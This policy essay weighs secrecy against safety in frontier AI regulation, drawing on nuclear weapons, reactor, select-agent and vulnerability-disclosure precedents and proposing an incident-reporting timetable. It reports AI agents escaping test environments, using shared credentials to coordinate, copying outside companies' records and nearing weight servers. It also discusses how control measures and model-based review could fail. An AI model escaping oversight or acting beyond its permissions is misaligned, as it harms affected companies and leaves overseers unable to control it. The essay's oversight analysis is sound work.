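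In that attack, more separation between machines would have made people safer. OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credentials for Artifactory, and agents that were supposed to be working alone used them to build their first message board. The company has since removed the shared credentials from new jobs and now requires stronger barriers between jobs that run model-written code. These barriers separate programs but don't stop employees from telling each other what went wrong.

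Rules designed for human thieves may need some changes before they work against a model. Requiring a second person's approval is a good defence against an agent that has stolen an employee's account, provided the reviewer is human and pays attention. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That saves time and is sensible if the company is worried about an outside attacker, but if it is worried about the model itself, a person has to review any change that could weaken the controls on the model.

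## The nuclear precedent and secret AI research

AI developers choose most of the security measures for their models themselves. In June 2026 the US government began adding its own, and it has kept some of the rules secret. Opponents of secret AI research often cite the history of nuclear weapons, where secrecy made some accidents more likely and hid others from the people they harmed. Supporters of tighter control cite the same history because spies stole the plans for the bomb.

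### Securitization

In security studies, securitization means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that officials may take exceptional measures and fewer people may make decisions, with less debate and disclosure than usual. Louise Marie Hurel, the lead author of the taskforce report on evaluators' access, applies the idea to AI in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary from the summer of 2026. She cites signs such as Britain renaming its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart's new focus on national security, the habit of calling models "capabilities", and the export controls that had just cut off two of Anthropic's models.

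Hurel accepts that security officials should take an interest in frontier AI. She objects that a few people are deciding who may use the models, when and on what terms, and that outsiders cannot see those terms.

Congress also acted quickly when it treated pathogens as a security threat after the anthrax letters. But it passed a public law, and anyone can read the list of select agents and the duties that come with them, whereas the equivalent list for AI is secret.

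### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret computer systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

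A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licences.

R&D World (2026) reported that the review period had come down from 90 days to 30. That is still a long time for a company racing its competitors, since one tracker cited in the article put the typical gap between a leading developer's releases at 49 days. RUSI's commentary asks whether 30 days was chosen because a review of hacking skills takes that long or because the two sides could agree on it.

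Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum on AI and national security that offers companies help with vetting their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. In these partnerships, the agencies may also share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks and help secure data centres. Trump also asked for a classified annex and a plan for high-security government computing facilities.

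Parts of the memorandum serve safety. It makes research on reliable and controllable AI a priority for the national security agencies. "Controllability" here means that people can monitor and correct a system. The agencies must also write standard methods for testing AI, which they will publish only "where appropriate". Civilian developers would benefit from this work only if they could read it.

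The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety to AI security. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later rescinded, covered matters such as making AI follow human values, while the new one is mostly about cyberattacks. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems gives hackers another target.

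### What followed

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Other companies saw the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August and agreed to it. However, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Sources told Axios that a covered model had to be closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, and that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art".

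Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The government has a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign agency could learn which hacking skills the NSA finds hardest to defend against. There seems to be no equally good reason for withholding the framework, which the White House could have published without the thresholds.

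At the end of August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A week later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over how little they had revealed. The Trump administration's AI framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

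The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it judged the safety of its own plants, although the NSA does not build the models it tests.

Developers may also doubt that the review is really voluntary. A law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order, so companies knew that the government could use such controls if persuasion failed.

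The government has been more open about the accord that six companies signed in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress may also ask more questions now that Democrats have won both chambers. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

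### The argument from precedent

Opponents of secret AI research rarely set out their argument from nuclear history in full. It can be put in four steps:

1. Secrecy made nuclear weapons work less safe.
2. Research on the most capable AI resembles that work in the ways that made secrecy harmful.
3. Strict security control by the state would bring the same kind of secrecy to AI.
4. So such control would make AI less safe.

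The argument omits the benefits of secrecy. State control that hides accidents could still make people safer overall if it prevented a theft that would have done more harm. A defender of the argument would have to show that hidden accidents would do more harm than the theft, or that the state could prevent the theft without hiding accidents.

### What the nuclear record supports

Secrecy harmed nuclear safety most clearly when it hid a hazard from the people exposed to it, such as the workers handling uranium solution at Oak Ridge and the families living downwind of Hanford. There is much less evidence that hiding weapon designs caused accidents, and cleared engineers fixed dangerous designs without publishing them. Some of the secrecy came from fear of lawsuits rather than spies, and an agency or company can fear lawsuits without having any security rules.

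The Soviet nuclear programme is a useful comparison because it was more secretive than the American one. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people from their homes. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989. Soviet plants were also built more hastily and with less money than American ones, so secrecy alone can't explain the accident, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that more secrecy is harmless.

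### How far AI research resembles weapons work

Physicists at Los Alamos already understood the danger at Oak Ridge and could calculate how much uranium was safe. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation to show that a very capable AI model will behave as intended. Secrecy could therefore do more harm in AI, because it would keep people from discovering how to do this as well as from learning it from others.

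In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argues that the first company to build AI as good as the best people at every intellectual task may keep it secret and use it to speed up its own research. A small group of employees would then decide whether the AI was safe, under pressure to keep going, while most of the world's experts did not know it existed. He also fears that this group could gain enormous power. He wants developers to tell the public what their best internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for thinking them safe.

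Outside researchers can study the models that companies sell, and much of what they learn probably applies to stronger ones. But some problems appear only in the strongest models. Outsiders studying OpenAI's older models, for example, could not have seen that a newer one would keep trying to escape its test environment.

Nuclear accidents also left evidence that outsiders could collect. Edward Martell found plutonium from Rocky Flats by digging up soil. An AI model's escape during a test is in this respect easier to hide than a plutonium fire, because the traces are in the developer's own logs and nobody else will find any unless the model reaches someone else's computers.

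A stolen AI model could also be used sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test a copy until August 1949, largely because it first had to build the factories. Someone who steals a model's weights could run them within days on rented computers. The best argument for erring on the side of secrecy is that nobody can recall a copied file, whereas a government that has kept an accident report secret for too long can still publish it.

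The argument for secrecy applies mainly to the weights and to information that would help someone steal them. Protecting these does not require a company to hide how its model behaved. Delaying an accident report also creates a risk that another developer will repeat the accident in the meantime. If the accident is a model copying itself out of the company, that copy, like stolen weights, cannot be recalled.

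The government could keep almost everything about nuclear bombs secret because they had no customers. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. This is a good objection to comparing released models with weapons, but it does not apply to the models that companies keep back, which became more important in 2026. According to R&D World, Anthropic and OpenAI both began in April to limit their strongest hacking models to approved partners. An unreleased model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

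Nuclear power may be a better precedent than nuclear weapons for AI, which has so many buyers. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, which meant declassifying a good deal of information and licensing plants through public hearings. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split up the agency in 1974.

### Whether state control would bring the same secrecy

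The best-known proposal for state control is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), essays he published after OpenAI dismissed him. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI. Companies would take part much as defence contractors do, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up can defend itself against Chinese intelligence, and that an elected government rather than a chief executive should control a technology of such military importance. No such project is publicly known, though the June memorandum would bring the agencies and the companies closer together.

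Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes more graduated controls. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety evaluations, while the state protected their weights and new methods. For the most dangerous models, he wants audited data centres, government clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He supports this despite having written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy.

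Arnold's evidence is about theft and sabotage. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct a small model's design from its hardware's power use. He compares AI developers to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, and argues, correctly, that publishing safety tests cannot keep spies out. But keeping spies out would not prevent accidents.

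His proposed thresholds include a model's ability to make decisions on its own and to preserve its goals when someone tries to change them. These are the traits that safety researchers most need to study, so the models most likely to cause an accident would be the hardest for outsiders to examine. He could reduce this conflict between secrecy and safety by classifying the weights and methods but not the results of safety tests.

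Private developers already keep many secrets, and no general duty requires them to tell the public about accidents. If California's complaint is accurate, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. The alternative to state secrecy is therefore often company secrecy, and state secrecy has some advantages over it. Congressional committees and inspectors general can read classified files, and most classified records are eventually opened, while a company can keep its files closed forever.

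A company employee who tells a journalist about an accident risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. Whistleblower laws generally don't protect such disclosures to the press. Officials, unlike companies, can also classify the work of outsiders who help the government.

Clearances also give the state some influence over who works on the inside. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with four others, describes a defence contract that requires clearances for everyone who works on a leading company's models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, as well as some employees sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears will talk. No such case is known at a real developer, though the contract is similar to what Arnold proposes.

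Governments can keep research secret and still warn people about its dangers. On 2 December the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In a joint statement with other officials, it added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. Banks and hospitals can start replacing their encryption without knowing what the discoveries are. Hanford's managers could have warned their neighbours in the same way. Officials may be less open about an accident that embarrasses them, and it is not encouraging that the framework remains unpublished.

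### Whether secrecy buys time

Aschenbrenner's main safety argument is that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down when a model looks dangerous, while one only two months ahead does not. Theft would erase the lead. His historical example is a secret that physicists kept on their own initiative in 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, partly because cost also influenced the German army's choice.

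The graphite secret concerned a method, and keeping it from Germany put no American workers or nearby residents in danger. It therefore supports secrecy about how to build a technology, but not about its accidents.

A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. Suppose a developer is three months ahead, and 100 safety researchers inside the company and 100 outside can study its newest model. If it spends the whole lead on safety, they do 600 researcher-months of work. Now suppose strict secrecy extends the lead to 12 months but excludes the outsiders. If the developer spends all 12 months on safety, the 100 insiders do 1,200 researcher-months, twice as much. If it spends only three months on safety and the rest building a stronger model, they do 300, half as much as without secrecy. In this hypothetical example, secrecy leads to more safety research only if the developer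 spends more than six months of its lead on safety. The example also assumes that insiders and outsiders are equally useful, although Kokotajlo argues that insiders tend to share the same blind spots.

Nuclear history partly supports Aschenbrenner here. Hanford cut its iodine emissions while the United States was the only country with the bomb, and carried out the Green Run soon after the first Soviet test. But the country was also no longer at war in the late 1940s, which by itself made wartime risks harder to justify.

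Secrecy also gains little time if the secrets are already exposed. Daily Sabah cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the leading developers are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A developer at that level probably cannot stop a leading state agency from stealing its secrets. Strict rules about what employees and evaluators may say could then keep the public from learning of an accident that Chinese intelligence could read about in the company's files.

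In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against a crash government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expect that a country afraid of losing the race would sabotage the leader, at first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking its data centres. They think this threat could deter every government from racing for overwhelming power. They still want companies to keep model weights away from terrorists and criminals.

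This kind of deterrence works only if rivals know roughly how far along the others are. Simon Mattias Koser, who co-founded an AI start-up, told R&D World that governments could monitor data centres as they monitor uranium enrichment, because the largest ones are very hard to hide. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what the model inside can do, so governments would also rely on spies. A rival's intelligence service might then know more about an escaped model than the people whose computers the model had attacked.

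## Arrangements meant to serve both aims

Several industries have tried to keep the benefits of security without causing or hiding accidents. Nuclear power plants check each new security measure for its effect on safety. Congress has sent outsiders with security clearances to examine secret weapons. People who find software flaws often keep them secret only for a fixed time.

### Checking every change for both

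At a nuclear power plant the main security worry is sabotage, because an attacker could release radioactive material without stealing any. Measures against sabotage can obstruct people dealing with an accident. A barrier that delays attackers also delays the fire brigade, and a guard's line of fire may cross the path to equipment that operators need. Thick concrete around a machine can make routine maintenance harder. Safety work can also weaken security, for instance when workers turn off the power for a repair and the cameras go off too. These examples come from the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety.

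The group recommends that safety and security specialists examine every change to a plant's design, layout or procedures before anyone makes it. It also recommends putting one chain of command in charge of both safety and security and holding joint exercises.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, legally requires operators to assess possible harm to safety and security before changing a plant or its security. The rule, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, covers urgent changes as well as planned ones.

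NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) explains how to comply. Security specialists review proposed changes in areas such as maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, and safety staff review changes to security. The guide lists problems they might otherwise miss, such as a trailer parked where it blocks the guards' view or a chemical tank beside a guard's firing position. Auditors must check the arrangement at least every two years.

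The evidence that reactors needed this rule is mixed. In 1983 an NRC staff committee visited five plants and found that security rules had not significantly affected safety, though they had the potential to. Security became much tighter after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2006 the NRC proposed requiring plants to assess changes, partly in response to a petition. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, agreed in 2007 that existing plant programmes could meet the requirement, but complained that the draft guidance was unclear about how.

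Joint review may matter more if the NRC gives plants more freedom. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, proposes replacing many detailed security rules with performance goals, and estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the regulator $45 million to $52 million a year. Each plant would then design more of its own measures, so its reviewers would have to find conflicts between safety and security that the NRC might have noticed when writing a detailed rule.

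When safety and security really conflict, the IAEA's advisers say to choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. They also admit that it is difficult to estimate how likely an attack is. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by asking how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to be worthwhile.

Suppose a serious fire breaks out once in 50 years, and a new barrier delays the fire brigade enough to raise the chance that such a fire causes a radioactive release from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The barrier then causes one extra release in 500,000 years. If it would stop one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise cause a release, such attacks would have to happen more than once in 50,000 years for the barrier to make the public safer. Specialists who disagree about how often they would happen may still agree on whether the rate is above or below that figure.

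Joint review works less well for documents than for barriers. The IAEA's advisers recommend openness about safety and confidentiality about security, with exceptions. For example, a detailed analysis of how a reactor could fail might be kept confidential because it could show a saboteur what to break. The advisers let a plant's management decide which documents are exceptions, but managers may also want to hide something embarrassing.

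An AI developer could use the same check before it puts a project in a tent or lowers a cap on outgoing data. The safety reviewer would have to know what was inside the tent to judge whether anyone outside needed to know it. A few reviewers with access to every tent could do this, but they would be obvious targets for spies. A company's own review also can't stop a government order that takes effect the same day, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did in June.

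### The Drell panel

A review by colleagues may be too gentle, and it does nothing to reassure the public. Congress tried a different approach in 1990, after doubts about the safety of American nuclear weapons became public. The Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials admitted to the Senate that several types of warhead had had problems that could scatter radioactive debris. The officials said all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories cast doubt on that claim.

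The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford, who led the panel, and Charles Townes of Berkeley had both advised the government for many years. John Foster had once directed Livermore, one of the laboratories that design warheads. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, came out in December 1990.

The panel could examine secret information about individual weapons, and it drew on two earlier government reviews. It visited a submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, but did not have time to see the Army's weapons in the field.

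The most worrying finding was that an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads than experts had believed. It came from new computer models, made possible because computers had recently become fast enough to simulate an accidental explosion in three dimensions rather than two. Only about half the stockpile had the modern system of strong and weak links, and only a quarter had the newer kind of explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire and scatter plutonium.

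The panel was concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after insiders knew about them. One reason was that the military service that used each weapon chaired the committees reviewing it, and most of the members worked for that service. Cleared insiders had found the problems despite the secrecy, but secrecy had kept the warnings from people who could have pressed the government to act.

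The panel put its analysis of individual weapons in a classified chapter and published the rest. In the public part, the panel explains, for example, that in 1983 designers chose the ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident missiles, because the safer explosive is heavier. Using the safer one could have cut the missile's range by about a tenth or its load from eight warheads to seven. The warheads sit around a rocket motor that could itself detonate, perhaps in a loading accident. Readers could judge whether the range was worth the risk without learning how to build the warhead.

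The quickest change came before the panel reported. Safety specialists had warned privately since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber carrying the SRAM-A missile might scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Defense Secretary took the missile off bombers standing ready for take-off only in June 1990, after the concern became public.

According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the panel's concerns had been "mostly resolved" by 1995, partly by retiring older weapons. The group criticises the weapons programme, which makes its judgement more convincing. However, the Cold War was ending, and the government would have retired many of these weapons anyway. The Navy kept the W88, which still uses the ordinary explosive.

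A panel like this can only advise, and the public has to trust it about the classified chapter. Its members need enough experience to understand the weapons, so they have probably worked with the people they are reviewing. A clearance does not guarantee access, as the nuclear safety board discovered in 2026. The Drell panel had the advantage of working for the congressional committee that oversees the weapons programme.

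The panel also wanted permanent critics inside the system, which it called red teams. Los Alamos and Livermore would lead reviews of each other's warheads and could take unresolved disagreements directly to the two responsible cabinet secretaries. AI developers could not easily copy this because they are commercial rivals, but a government agency or a cleared nonprofit could act as the red team.

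### Secrecy with an end date

A person who finds a flaw in a widely used program has to choose between publishing it and keeping it secret, much as an AI developer does after an accident. The usual compromise is to tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed time, so that the maker can't put off the repair forever.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix so that users can install it first. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2025, the team has also named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, without giving technical details.

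Because the date is fixed, the company with the most to lose from publication does not decide when it happens. Neither the select agent law nor California's SB 53 sets such a date. Hanford had no such date, and the government revealed the Green Run only 37 years later, when the children who had drunk the milk were adults.

The delay can fail if people don't use the time. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired in March. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for years and kept it for its own use until someone stole and published the method for exploiting it. That secrecy had left Windows users exposed to anyone who stole the method, and the repair didn't protect organisations that hadn't installed it by May.

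A virus can't be patched, and a method of getting round one AI model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, so publication might never happen if it had to wait for a fix. Publishing everything on a fixed date, however, could release instructions for causing harm. The solution is to set a date for describing the accident but leave out those instructions. Most laboratory accidents need no such delay, but if a vial is missing, the police may need a few days to search before a thief learns that anyone has noticed.

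### Matching controls to risk

The select agent rules apply mainly to organisms on a list, so laboratories doing very different kinds of work can face similar requirements. In 2015 a National Science and Technology Council committee proposed studying whether officials could base safety and security oversight on risk instead. It also suggested considering exemptions from some security rules for laboratories that keep an agent only to check that their tests work.

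The Federal Select Agent Program then had Sandia National Laboratories review its oversight. For the resulting report, *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, researchers read earlier studies, interviewed programme staff and regulated institutions, and assembled a panel of experts. They also examined how other agencies, countries and industries, including aviation, offshore drilling and nuclear power, oversee work that could cause great harm, to see if the programme could borrow their methods. The report made five findings and suggested actions. Its subtitle refers to "risk-based" oversight, which means putting the strictest controls on the most dangerous work.

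Serving both aims is difficult because the risk of an accident and the risk of theft do not rise and fall together. The ratings below are rough.

| Work | Danger of an accident | Value to a thief | Where to be strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning *Brucella* into an airborne mist | High | Moderate | Training and protective equipment |
| Storing frozen anthrax spores | Low while frozen | High | Access to the freezer |
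| Growing the MERS virus | High | Low, in officials' view in 2015 | Safety inspections |
| Keeping a small sample of a dangerous strain to check a test | Low | High | Access to the sample |

A single overall score would hide these differences and make the exemption for laboratories that check their tests look better than it is. Such a laboratory may have few accidents, but a thief could grow its strain just as easily as one from a research laboratory. The exemption would be much safer if it covered only strains too weak to cause serious disease.

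Risk-based oversight also depends on knowing what a laboratory does. Texas A&M had not told the government about its aerosol work, so its risk score would have been too low. The anthrax bacteria that the Defense Department's laboratory shipped for 12 years would have scored near zero, because everyone thought they were dead. Inspectors should therefore visit some low-scoring sites at random, to catch scoring mistakes and to discourage laboratories from understating their risks.

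AI models also need two ratings, one for the risk of theft and one for the risk of accidents. A weak model may not be worth stealing but could still cause an accident if a company lets it control important systems. A powerful model stored on a disconnected machine may be worth stealing but is unlikely to cause an accident.

### Who should learn what after an AI incident

The following invented example combines these arrangements. A developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model's agents find an unknown flaw in a commercial program that fetches software, reach the internet and copy customer records from two small companies. An engineer notices on a Monday and stops the test. Nobody is hurt and no weights have left the network, but the agents have reached a machine one step from the server that stores the weights.

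For each fact, the developer and the regulator can ask who could prevent harm by knowing it now and what a thief could do with it. The deadlines in this suggested timetable are counted from the discovery.

| When | Who | What they should receive | What the developer may withhold from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Regulator | A short notice saying what happened and whether any agents are still running | Nothing it asks for |
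| 24 hours | The two companies | What the agents did on their systems and which records they copied | Details of its own network |
| 24 hours | Maker of the faulty program | The flaw | The rest of the incident |
| 3 days | Other developers | The program's name and the signs to look for in their logs | How to exploit the flaw |
| 7 days | Regulator | A full account, including the agents' route | Nothing |
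| 7 days | Public | The developer's name, the date, the number of agents and the harm | The program's name and the route |
| 30 days | Cleared reviewers | Logs, the agents' reasoning, interviews with staff and use of the model at the developer's site | Nothing relevant |
| 30 days after the repair, and no later than 90 days after discovery | Public | The flaw, the causes, any missed warnings and the reviewers' conclusions | Passwords and the path to the weights |

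The regulator's two deadlines are the same ones laboratories already meet for select agents. The first notice can be brief because the developer may know little by then. The two companies need to hear early so they can protect their customers, and nothing should stop them from speaking publicly.

Other developers need a warning before the public does because they may be running the same program. But these rivals may leak it. If nine companies receive the warning and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of at least one leak is 17% after one month and 42% after three. The warning should therefore help a company find an escape in its logs without explaining how to repeat it.

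The announcement after seven days may encourage attackers to probe the developer's network while the flaw is still open. The developer can reduce that risk by disconnecting the program first. If the developer can't do that, the regulator could allow a short delay, provided the regulator records the reason and sets a new date. The developer should not have that power, because it would also benefit from a delay for reasons unrelated to security.

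Like the Drell panel, the cleared reviewers could produce a public report and a secret annex. They should decide the wording of the public report, and the developer should be able to remove only passwords, customers' details and the path to the weights. If the reviewers think the company's own account is misleading, they should be free to say so, even when they can't explain why in public.

If a spy had instead copied the weights, the police might want to delay the public announcement to avoid alerting the spy. Other developers should still get their warning within three days, since the spy may try the same method on them. The public announcement should follow within 30 days, because organisations may have to defend themselves against the stolen model.

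This timetable would have changed little about when the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI identified itself as the source eight days after the attack ended. The timetable could have mattered much more for the incidents that California says the company never disclosed. But a full review of more than 80 incidents would overwhelm a small group of reviewers. A sensible rule would apply the full timetable only when agents enter someone else's systems or come close to the weights, and put other incidents on a public list like the one Galveston posted. Companies that report on time could also face lower penalties, as pilots do.

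The weakest part of the timetable is its starting point. OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign in June 2026 and let the test continue. A company could honestly date its discovery of an escape weeks after an employee first saw the evidence. The timetable should therefore start when any employee has good reason to suspect an escape, and the reviewers should check that date against the logs.
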